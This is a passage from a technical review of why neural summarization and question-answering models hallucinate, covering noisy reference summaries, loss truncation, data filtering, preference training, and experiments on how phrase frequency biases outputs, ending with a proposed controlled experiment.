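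Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, point out that CAD changes two things at once. Removing a passage from a prompt also means changing the instruction to use it. They therefore make two separate comparisons. In one, they replace the instruction with its opposite, telling the model to ignore the passage. In the other, they keep the instruction but substitute a passage from a different example. If $\ell$ is a word's log-probability with the full prompt, and $\ell_D$ and $\ell_E$ are its log-probabilities after these two changes, the score is

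$$\ell + \gamma_D(\ell - \ell_D) + \gamma_E(\ell - \ell_E)$$

Lee and colleagues set $\gamma_D$ to 1.0 and $\gamma_E$ to 0.5. Across six models, their method raised scores by 7.2 points on questions whose passages contradicted what the models had learned, and by 0.8 points on ordinary questions. CAD raised scores by 7.8 points on the contradictory passages but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues did not test summaries. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sets the contrast by how much the model attends to the source, also tested only question answering.

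Substituting another article could suit summarization better than removing the article, because the summarizer would still be doing its normal task. Averaging its predictions over many such articles would approximate the marginal probability, but would require much more computation. If the substitutes were all on the same topic, such as other reports of fires, the average would also show which details the model tends to add to any report of that kind.

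## Training on reference summaries that their articles do not support

The other main explanation for hallucination is that models learn it from their reference summaries. About three quarters of XSum's reference summaries contain something their articles do not support, and maximum likelihood training rewards a model for reproducing it.

The two explanations are compatible. In the football reports, the model learns from the references to state a player's position, and it chooses "midfielder" because that position is common in the training data. If the references gave a position only when the article did, they would not train the model to guess one, however common midfielders were.

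Fine-tuning on reference summaries can make a model hallucinate more. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turn notes on a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each text found 29 hallucinations when the model worked from a prompt alone and 57 after it was fine-tuned on discharge instructions written by clinicians.

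The increase came entirely from unsupported additions, which rose from 21 to 50, while contradictions of the source fell from 8 to 7. Unsupported mentions of procedures rose from 2 to 11 and of medications from 1 to 8. The clinicians who wrote the references presumably knew more about their patients than the notes contained, just as the BBC's journalists knew more than the rest of their articles contained. The fine-tuned model also wrote more fluently, so its errors may have been harder to notice.

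### Ten stages of fine-tuning

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied when summarizers learn such behavior in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and the US broadcaster NPR's interviews in the MediaSum dataset. They saved each model at ten stages and had every version summarize the same 800 texts from its dataset.

At the start of fine-tuning, BART and PEGASUS both copied much of the source's wording, probably because of their pretraining. On XSum, BART's copying fell to about the level of the human summaries after 10% of fine-tuning, and PEGASUS's after about 30%. On CNN/DailyMail, copying leveled off after 30% for BART and 60% for PEGASUS, but stayed well above the human level. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to the easiest examples, whose references mostly copy the article.

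Unsupported content came later in training. The researchers used an automatic classifier to estimate the share of generated sentences with factual errors. On XSum, this share gradually rose during training even though the amount of copying had stopped changing. The researchers had expected it to fall. On the other two datasets, errors became more common when the models copied less.

BART's ROUGE-1 score on XSum also rose after the first 10% of training, from 41.9 to 44.7. Some of that gain may have come from learning to add the same kinds of unsupported details as the references.

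In one example, the article describes a suspect package at an MP's office in Belfast. Early in training, BART learned to predict the word "package" in the reference summary with high confidence. It learned to predict "Party", which the researchers class as unsupported by the article, later and with less confidence. They report the same difference in confidence generally, which suggests a way to find unsupported content without checking the article.

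### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text. For example, one headline about a Microsoft product launch added "Thursday". The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts.

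Such references can have a large effect on training because the loss has no upper limit. A word with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, about as much as twenty words with a probability of 0.5 combined. To keep its total loss low, a model has to give some probability to every kind of reference, including unsupported ones.

Loss truncation limits this effect in three steps:

1. Train on all the examples for a while, so that the losses become informative.
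2. Estimate the loss that a chosen fraction $c$ of recent examples exceeds.
3. Continue training, but ignore every example above that cutoff.

Kang and Hashimoto also proved a bound on how easily a perfect classifier could distinguish the model's text from human text. If $\hat p$ is the model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution of human text and $p_t$ what remains after truncation, then

$$\lVert \hat p - p_{\text{ref}} \rVert_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\Vert\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

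The left side is 0 if the two are identical and can't exceed 1. For Gigaword, the researchers set $c$ to 0.6, so the last two terms add up to 1.56, which is more than the left side can ever be. The bound therefore guarantees nothing in their main experiment, and the case for the method depends on its experimental results.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. But the 3.79 depended partly on an extra step, which sampled many headlines and chose at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. The researchers did not report a rating for the ordinary model with the same step, so it is unclear how much truncation contributed. The extra step also reduced a measure of diversity from 0.88 to 0.12, below the 0.18 of beam search. This drop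 may reflect heavier use of stock phrases, which would be a sign of frequency bias.

On XSum, Goyal and colleagues found that dropping whole summaries from training did not make BART more factual. They suggest that three or four unsupported words have little effect on the average loss of a 20-word summary. They then tried ignoring every individual word whose loss was above the median, starting after 5,000 of 10,000 training steps. The error rate fell, while ROUGE and the amount of copying stayed about the same.

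### Common phrases have low loss

Loss truncation relies on unsupported content being hard to predict, but stock phrases are easy to predict even when the article doesn't support them. In the reference summary for one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" has signed a contract with "the Championship club until 2018". The article doesn't give Lam's first name or position, the club's division, or the year the contract ends. The method dropped "Jack", "Championship", "until", "2018" and "flank", but kept the "er" that completes "flanker" because it is easy to predict after "flank".

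Truncation would probably treat "in our series of letters from African journalists" the same way, perhaps dropping the first word or two and keeping the rest. That could be enough to stop the model from starting the phrase, but the model would already have trained on it during the first half of the run.

Truncation could make frequency bias worse. In the made-up football example, 35% of the summaries used "midfielder", 8% used "goalkeeper" and 12% gave no position. If the summaries were otherwise equally easy to predict, dropping the 20% with the highest loss would remove every summary with "goalkeeper" and every summary without a position. "Midfielder" would then appear in 44% of the remaining summaries, and the model would no longer be trained on any reference that left the position out.

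In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested on five datasets whether unsupported details have higher loss, as loss truncation assumes. They compared BART's loss on names, dates, numbers and similar details that appeared in the source with its loss on those that did not. On plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews, the assumption held, with an average loss of 1.59 for unsupported details and 0.33 for supported ones. On XSum, unsupported details were easier to predict, with an average loss of 0.95 compared with 1.35 for supported ones.

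The XSum result would make sense if many of the dataset's unsupported details were common. But this BART had been fine-tuned on XSum before the experiment, so it had probably been trained on the same summaries. The result also conflicts with what Goyal and colleagues report, and with van der Poel and colleagues' finding that BART's predictions are less certain at the start of a hallucination. Averaging over whole names may hide that uncertainty, because the later pieces of a name are easy to predict.

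The Cochrane data also provided a small test with a real stock phrase. Many of its references contain "The evidence is current to" and a date, although the source gives no date. In the published outputs for one review, an ordinary fine-tuned BART gave February 2019, and another system gave both May 2017 and March 2017. BART with loss truncation left the statement out. Truncation can therefore remove a stock phrase, but perhaps it did so here because the date is hard to predict, and "There is insufficient evidence to support the use" contains no date.

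On the Cochrane test set, loss truncation cut the share of summaries with an unsupported detail from 69.3% to 42.7%. A version that used only the loss on names and similar details cut it to 20.6%, but the ROUGE score fell from 44.7 to 21.8, so the summaries also changed in other ways. On XSum, the two versions reduced the share only from 76.9% to 72.6% and 75.5%, respectively.

### Summaries that are easy to predict without the article

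Stock phrases are easier to identify by a model's loss when the model isn't given the article. In *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency* (2023), Song, Park and colleagues trained GPT-2 on XSum's reference summaries alone and used it to measure how predictable each summary was. They also measured each summary's loss under a BART model that was given the article.

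They then split the training set in half three ways, by each measure and by the difference between the two, and fine-tuned BART eight times on each half. The table shows average scores on QuestEval, an automatic metric that checks whether the article and the summary give the same answers to questions. The margins of error are below 0.1.

| How the halves differ | Better half | Worse half |
| --- | --- | --- |
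| Loss with the article | 21.24 (low) | 21.05 (high) |
| Loss without the article | 21.24 (high) | 20.86 (low) |
| Loss without minus loss with | 21.40 (high) | 20.77 (low) |

Loss truncation corresponds to the first row. The second row matters more for frequency bias, because training on summaries with predictable wording made BART less faithful. The third row has the largest gap. Its measure is essentially the pointwise mutual information between the article and the summary, a quantity that van der Poel and colleagues used to choose words during decoding. All the gaps are small, and the scores were computed automatically.

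For example, one article described a lightsaber class in Cheltenham with six pupils. The summary from BART trained on the more predictable references stated that "Hundreds of people are taking part". The summary from the model trained on references with the largest difference between the two losses correctly stated that an academy had opened in Cheltenham, but it also added a quotation about learning to "fight like a Jedi".

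#### Giving the model the wrong article

Song and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that less factual summarizers behave more like models that write without reading the article. They tested BART on CNN/DailyMail and XSum with three training objectives. The first was ordinary maximum likelihood. The second, unlikelihood training, also penalizes the model for giving probability to summaries with deliberate errors. The third, contrastive training, makes the model's internal representations of correct summaries similar to each other and different from those of incorrect ones.

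The researchers gave each model the beginning of a reference summary, along with either the summary's own article or an unrelated one. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the next word in the reference, counting only nouns, verbs and numbers. If a model relies on the article, this probability should be much lower with the unrelated one. They used summaries from Newsroom to compare models trained on different datasets. The table gives the results for ordinary training.

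| Training data | Newsroom summaries | Right article | Wrong article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | Mostly copied | 0.775 | 0.085 |
| XSum | Mostly copied | 0.600 | 0.083 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Mostly reworded | 0.222 | 0.058 |
| XSum | Mostly reworded | 0.198 | 0.057 |

The XSum model's performance fell less than the other model's when it was given the wrong article, and Song and colleagues conclude that it depends less on the article. But the two models did about equally well with the wrong article, so the XSum model's drop was smaller because it gained less from the right article, not because it was better at guessing the summary. With unlikelihood training, the XSum model's performance instead fell slightly more than the other model's.

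The conditional entropy of the predictions gave a similar result. On copied summaries, the wrong article raised it by 2.49 for the CNN/DailyMail model and 1.94 for the XSum model. On reworded summaries, which are closer to XSum's own, the increases were almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.62.

When given the wrong article, models trained with either alternative objective assigned lower probabilities to the reference words than the ordinarily trained model did. This fits the hypothesis, because an earlier study had found models trained with these objectives more factual. But the model trained with unlikelihood also assigned the lowest probabilities when given the right article, so this training may simply have made it less confident.

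### Removing or rewriting bad references

A more direct approach is to check each reference against its article before training. In the football example, this would have the opposite effect from loss truncation. Where an article doesn't give a position, a perfect filter would remove every reference that states one and keep only the 12% that leave it out.

The main drawback of filtering is that it removes so much data. *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) filtered XSum by whether the names in each reference appeared in the article, which left 50,270 of about 204,000 examples. With BART trained on this subset, ROUGE-1 fell from 45.7 to 41.7, and the share of the references' names that it reproduced fell from 53.7% to 42.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of those names are not in the articles and a faithful model should not produce them.

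To avoid discarding data, the researchers trained a base model on everything and then fine-tuned one copy on clean references and another on noisy ones. They combined the parameters $\theta$ of the three models:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha(\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta_{\text{noisy}})$$

One version raised the share of XSum summaries in which an automatic checker found no error from 34.8% to 40.6%, with almost no loss in ROUGE. A larger $\alpha$ raised the share to 48.8% but lowered ROUGE-1 by about two points. The same checker had selected the clean references, so this measure favors the method. On a separate entailment measure, the first version's score rose only from 22.7 to 23.1.

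Flores and Cohan compared removing whole examples with removing only the sentences that contained unsupported names, dates or numbers. On the Cochrane data, removing whole examples left only 245 of 3,568. Removing sentences kept nearly all of the examples, but in the published example BART still stated that the evidence was up to date "at 31 December 2017". On XSum, where each summary is one sentence, both methods removed about 46% of the examples and reduced the share of summaries with an unsupported detail from 76.9% to about 70%.

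Filters that check names can't catch unsupported phrases that contain no names, such as "police have arrested a man" or "there is insufficient evidence". They would also keep XSum's recurring "All pictures are copyrighted", which probably has a low loss too. Counting identical summaries would easily find that sentence.

Entailment filters should do better with unsupported arrests because they check the whole claim. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) describes one for summaries of charts. In a manual check of 50 outputs, 4 contained hallucinations with filtering and 18 without it. The automatic scores did not clearly improve.

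When good references are scarce, rewriting the unsupported ones may be better than removing them. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) takes this approach with summaries of hospital stays, after several filtering strategies had performed poorly. It replaces unsupported sentences with revised ones and trains the summarizer on the revised references.

### Training on pairs of summaries

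Newer methods show a model two summaries of the same source and train it to prefer the more faithful one. Most use direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred summary $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $p_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred summary gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike maximum likelihood, this loss uses examples of what the model should not write.

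In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) create rejected summaries in a way that directly targets frequency bias. They fine-tune a model on half the data, then use it to summarize the other half. At each step, with a probability of 40% to 60%, the next word comes instead from the pretrained model, which receives the summary so far but not the source. The rejected summary therefore contains words that are likely regardless of the source. The preferred summary is the human reference.

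Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, instead compare two similar summaries by the same model, such as the top two beam search results. They use a pair only if two automatic faithfulness measures agree on which summary is better. The table shows both methods' AlignScores on XSum.

| Model | Study | Fine-tuned on XSum references first | Before | After |
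| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | Ye and colleagues | yes | 61.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | Ye and colleagues | yes | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Duong and colleagues | yes | 56.3 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Duong and colleagues | yes | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ye and colleagues | no | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | Ye and colleagues | no | 82.5 | 83.2 |

The "before" column is good evidence that the references matter. The four models fine-tuned on them scored between 56 and 62, even though Llama 2 and Mistral are much larger and newer than BART. The two models that were only prompted scored above 80. Some of this gap may come from copying, which AlignScore rewards.

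With Llama 2, Duong and colleagues' method also did better than the two decoding methods that subtract the prediction made without the source, CPMI (56.3) and context-aware decoding (57.6). But ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6. The method may also do little about stock phrases from the fine-tuning data. The "letters from African journalists" opening appears in XSum's references, so some of the preferred summaries would contain it, while the pretrained model has little reason to put it in the rejected ones.

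Ye and colleagues' method doesn't use the references to choose between summaries, so a summary can be chosen because it leaves out a detail that the references usually include. ChatGPT preferred the overall quality of the new Llama summaries to that of the old ones only 42% of the time, and its reasons suggested that it preferred more detail. Training on general human preferences had the opposite effect, lowering AlignScore on Reddit posts from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART and from 91.4 to 90.2 for Llama.

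The choice of rejected summaries matters too. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) made them by inserting errors into reference summaries. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.73 for faithfulness after ordinary fine-tuning. After preference training, it scored 0.71 when the only errors in the rejected summaries were altered names and facts, and 0.77 when those summaries also included a small amount of unsupported new material. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, preference training scored no higher than ordinary fine-tuning, at 0.93 and 0.96.

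Seethakantha and colleagues used a hallucination detector to guide the model in revising its own discharge instructions, then trained it to prefer the revised versions. Hallucinations fell to 15, about half as many as with a prompt alone. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but 8 contradictions of the source remained.

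## Experiments that vary frequency directly

None of those training methods changed only how often a phrase occurs, so they can't show whether frequency itself causes hallucinations. Filtering out unsupported references, for example, removes common phrases and also stops teaching the model to add details. A few teams have varied frequency on its own, but the experiments below all tested language models on tasks other than summarization, mostly answering questions and completing short statements.

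### Why a correlation is not enough

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that language models asked to name a research paper's authors hallucinate less as the paper's citation count rises. Citation count is a proxy for frequency, and it correlates with how often paper titles appear in a large text collection. But heavily cited papers differ from others in more than frequency. Their authors may be so closely tied to a topic that a model could guess them without knowing the paper. BART's nationality errors have the same problem, since the names that caused most of them may also have more distinctive spellings.

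A controlled experiment starts each run from the same model and uses the same amount of training and the same test questions. It must also keep the number of times the rare phrase appears fixed while varying how often the common phrase appears. If the common phrase replaces the rare one in the data, errors might rise only because the model saw too little of the rare one.

### Common statements that overshadow rare ones

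In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with a set ratio of common to rare statements. In their illustrative example, the common greeting "Happy New Year" overshadows the rare "Happy Groundhog Day", so a model given "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Year".

The two greetings share the word "Happy", and "New" or "Groundhog" determines the ending. The researchers define three quantities:

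- Relative popularity, $P = m/n$, where $m$ is the number of common statements and $n$ the number of rare ones.
- Relative length, $L$, which is the length of the shared text plus the distinguishing text, divided by the length of the distinguishing text. If each word is one token, $L$ is 2 for "Happy Groundhog".
- The relative hallucination rate, $R$, which is how often the model gives the common ending to the rare opening, divided by how often it gives that ending to the common opening, where it is correct.

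If a model writes "Year" after "Happy Groundhog" 40% of the time and after "Happy New" 80% of the time, $R$ is 40/80, or 0.5. Dividing by the second rate adjusts for models that have not fully learned the common statement.

The actual training sentences were strings of random tokens, so the models could not have been trained on them before. The ratio $P$ ranged from 2 to 100. In the researchers' examples, each set has one rare statement and several common ones that share an ending but differ in their distinguishing words. The football reports are similar, since many different articles have summaries that mention a midfielder.

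The hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of popularity:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 5 common statements per rare one to 50 therefore raises the rate as much as going from 10 to 100. The researchers report relations of the same form for relative length and model size, so errors increased with longer shared text and with larger models. The relation can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit but a hallucination rate can't exceed 100%.

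Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted lines to predict errors in models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. In one task, five unrelated events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and a model made an error if it answered "Dubai" for the sixth. Across the tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50%. That is a good fit for lines estimated from random tokens. However, nothing in the sixth event pointed to Istanbul, so a model could only memorize the answer.

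#### OLMo and its training data

The researchers also questioned OLMo, whose training text is public. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By the researchers' count, the training data contained 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. When they asked who was *not* a physicist known for relativity, OLMo named Einstein. In that case, the common condition was only 1.6 times as frequent as the rare one.

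These are five selected examples without an error rate. They show that the errors occur where the data are unbalanced, but a fair test would also need questions where the counts are equal.

#### Errors that rise and then fall

The effect also depends on when training stops. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of several sizes on similar random data and tested them after each pass through it. Overshadowing climbed to nearly 100%, then declined as the models learned the rare statements. With higher popularity ratios and larger models, it started earlier but ended sooner. A model that looks worse early in training can therefore look better later, which complicates any law that gives one hallucination rate for each ratio.

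Their explanation is that common statements make up most of the loss at first, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements account for more of the remaining loss. *PretrainRL* (2026) makes the related argument that one fact in pretraining data may be hundreds of times as frequent as another and dominate the training objective. But a model can in principle learn both facts, so the imbalance matters most while training or capacity is limited.

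Recovery was faster at high ratios partly because Huang and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements to learn. At six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 rare statements at a ratio of 5 and about 4,300 at a ratio of 100. The model also recovered by memorizing statements from the training data, which a summarizer can't do because it works on new articles.

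#### Restoring the overlooked word

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which removes one token of the prompt at a time and checks whether the model's predictions change much. If removing "Groundhog" barely changes them, the model was probably making little use of the word. CoDA then applies the same kind of contrast as context-aware decoding, but leaves out only that word instead of the whole source.

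The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. In MemoTrap, the model must write a proverb with an unusual ending, and in NQ-Swap it receives a passage in which the dataset's makers replaced the real answer with another name. The last two rows use the researchers' own data.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, greedy | Llama 2 7B, CoDA | Mistral 7B, greedy | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
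| MemoTrap proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains were large, and general ability changed little. Llama 2's score fell from 42.7 to 41.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rose slightly on some other tests. In summarization, CoDA might help when the model overlooks a word in the article, such as "French" in the article about Jung Lee, but it can't restore a detail that the article leaves out, as in the fire reports.

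### Common words in an inference task

An older study changed the test questions instead of the training data. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could judge if one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. They suspected that models are more likely to predict entailment when the hypothesis has the more common predicate, meaning its verb or verb phrase. This shortcut often works because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs.

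To make the shortcut fail, the researchers replaced each premise's predicate with a random one that suited the same kinds of people or things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that Bush is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. Answering yes to the new pairs was therefore usually wrong. In a manual check, 86.6% of them had no entailment, 9.6% had one by accident, and 3.8% were unclear.

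Models might also output "yes" because they have memorized the hypothesis as a fact. To prevent this, the researchers replaced names with labels such as "location X". They could not search the models' training data, so they estimated word frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books. They dropped the one-third of pairs whose frequencies were closest.

With names hidden, LLaMA-65B was 1.6 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the hypothesis had the more common predicate as when the premise did. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. All three models are now several generations old, so these figures may not describe current models. Accidental entailments may also have inflated the ratios, because a rare, specific premise is more likely to entail a common, general hypothesis by chance than the reverse.

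The bias also hurt performance on the original questions. With names hidden, LLaMA scored 55.3 on questions where the shortcut gave the right answer and 34.9 on those where it gave the wrong one. Guessing scores 0.

This result matters indirectly for summarization because many automatic faithfulness measures use a model to judge whether the article entails the summary. If those models share the bias, the measures will too often rate common wording as faithful, which is a particular problem for a study of stock phrases. McKenna and colleagues did not test such measures.

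### A theory of shortcuts, tested on newer models

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical account of how frequency could override a prompt. In their model, a prompt brings up "keys", which are noticeable cues, and each key brings up a "task", such as recalling a particular relation. The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over these pairs:

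$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\,P(y \mid z;k,t)$$

Here $z$ is the prompt, $k$ a key and $t$ a task. Before the model sees the prompt, each pair $(k,t)$ has a weight $\pi(k,t)$ based on its frequency in pretraining. Suppose a prompt asks which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The link between relativity and Einstein is so common that the model may choose Einstein despite the "not".

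Their theorem compares the shortcut's answer with the correct one. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_c$ be the weights of the pairs behind the two answers, and $q_s$ and $q_c$ the probabilities that each pair leads to its own answer. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s\,q_s}{\pi_c\,q_c}$$

If the shortcut pair is ten times as frequent and both pairs lead to their answers with equal certainty, the wrong answer is at least about ten times as probable. But the theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two pairs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. For a summary, that assumption is reasonable only when the article does not give the player's position. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence in the prompt can suppress a shortcut.

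#### Scientists with similar biographies

The experiment tested four families of models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The models received either just the two names or full profiles of both scientists. The table gives error rates for different amounts of reasoning before the answer.

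| Model | Reasoning | Names only (%) | With profiles (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.23 | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.56 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.15 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26 | 0.00 |

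Many of the errors were not due to missing knowledge. When Claude made an error with low reasoning, it still answered two separate questions about the deciding fact correctly 61% of the time. Gemini's scores are harder to compare with the others because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions.

All eight versions made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple frequency account would predict. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning erred on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a scientist and a particular award, field or institution, not fame in general. They did not measure how common those links were in pretraining, so the results are consistent with their theory but do not test its claim about frequency.

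The models also made mistakes when the prompt stated everything they needed. On 500 everyday choices, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. In one question, an inspector was waiting to test a trailer's brakes, and a model advised walking over without the trailer. The researchers wrote these questions to make wrong answers tempting, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

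#### Changing how often a model sees a link

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, did vary frequency in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on 40 sentences about each person. At the highest setting, 28 sentences linked one person in a pair to one institution and 2 linked them to another, with the counts reversed for the other person. At the lowest setting, each link appeared twice for each person. Neutral sentences made up the rest of the 40.

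The test prompt contained both biographies and asked which person fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it could not distinguish the two people. The models were still biased towards the person whom training had linked to it more often. The team measured this bias by changing the institution and recording the shift in the wrong name's log-probability per token relative to the right name's. From the lowest setting to the highest, the bias rose from 0.03 to 0.23 for Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral 3.

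The team started every run from the same saved model and repeated it with three random seeds. The trend was upward in all nine cases. This is the cleanest evidence here that frequency can cause a preference, even when the prompt contains the relevant facts. The experiment does not show how many more answers were wrong, and the shift was small for Llama.

### When the source states the answer

A summarizer receives the article as input, so results from models that answer from memory only partly apply. On the scientist questions, for example, errors almost disappeared when the profiles were in the prompt.

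Frequency can affect whether a model follows a prompt that contradicts what it has learned. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave Pythia models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the models gave its real capital instead of the one in the prompt.

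Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated this with 31 models and found a clear frequency effect in 17. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because those models had seen enough text to know even rare countries well. But the researchers estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen's training data. When they replaced the one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the prompt more. This is encouraging for summarization, because an article is also a coherent passage.

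Instructions probably help as well. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) planted false facts among true statements and gave models two worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text. Every standard Transformer with at least 410 million parameters that they tested repeated the planted fact in at least 94.6% of cases, even in texts of 31 lines.

Frequency should therefore matter most when the article doesn't contain the relevant information. This is the case for the invented arrests, the first names missing from the article, and most of the other extrinsic hallucinations in XSum summaries. This explanation fits less well when BART calls a French writer South Korean, because the article gave the writer's nationality.

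In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to the case where a source text omits a detail. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which the pretrained model knew little about. In one version, the correct answers to these unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, each model's predictions approached the distribution of correct answers in the unfamiliar questions it was fine-tuned on.

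They also trained models to answer "I don't know". When the unfamiliar training examples had that answer, the model used it mainly for unfamiliar questions. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to random examples, the model used it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. So a phrase's total count isn't enough to predict where a model will use it. For summarization, it should matter whether "police have arrested a man" appears in reference summaries for articles that don't mention an arrest.

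### A test for summarization

The missing experiment would change how often a phrase appears in the fine-tuning summaries and measure how often the model then uses that phrase when the source article doesn't support it. Reports of fires would be a good subject. To rule out pretraining as a source, the phrases could name two invented bodies, such as "the Regional Fire Panel is investigating" and "the County Safety Board is investigating". Half the runs would swap the counts of the two names, in case one name is easier to learn.

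Three versions of the training data would separate the possible causes:

| Version | What changes in the training data | What the result would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | The Panel appears in 1%, 10% or 50% of fire summaries, always with a matching sentence in the article | If unsupported use rises with the share, frequency alone can cause hallucination |
| Unsupported | The same shares, but the articles never mention the Panel | If unsupported use rises only here, the model is copying the habit of adding details |
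| Mixed | Half of all fire summaries name one of the bodies without support, split 50:50, 75:25 or 95:5 | If the total stays the same and the more common name gains, frequency decides which detail the model adds |

Every run should start from the same pretrained model and use the same articles in the same order for the same number of steps. In the unsupported version, a neutral sentence should replace the one about the Panel to keep the articles the same length. Another run could assign the phrase to random articles instead of fire reports, keeping the total count the same, as Kang and colleagues did with "I don't know".

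The test set should consist of new fire reports that mention neither body. A second set should name the less common body, to test whether the model replaces it with the more common one. People would need to check the summaries for paraphrases, because a simple search would miss "the Panel has opened an inquiry". With 500 test articles per run, a rise in unsupported use from 5% to 10% would be about three standard errors, but the experiment would still need several random seeds because training runs differ.

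Each model should write summaries both by greedy decoding and by sampling, to separate what the model has learned from the effect of the decoding method. In the 75:25 run, for example, the model might name the Panel in about 75% of the sampled summaries that mention either body, and in nearly all of the greedy ones. Testing copies of the model saved during training would also be useful, since Huang and colleagues found that overshadowing can rise and fall.

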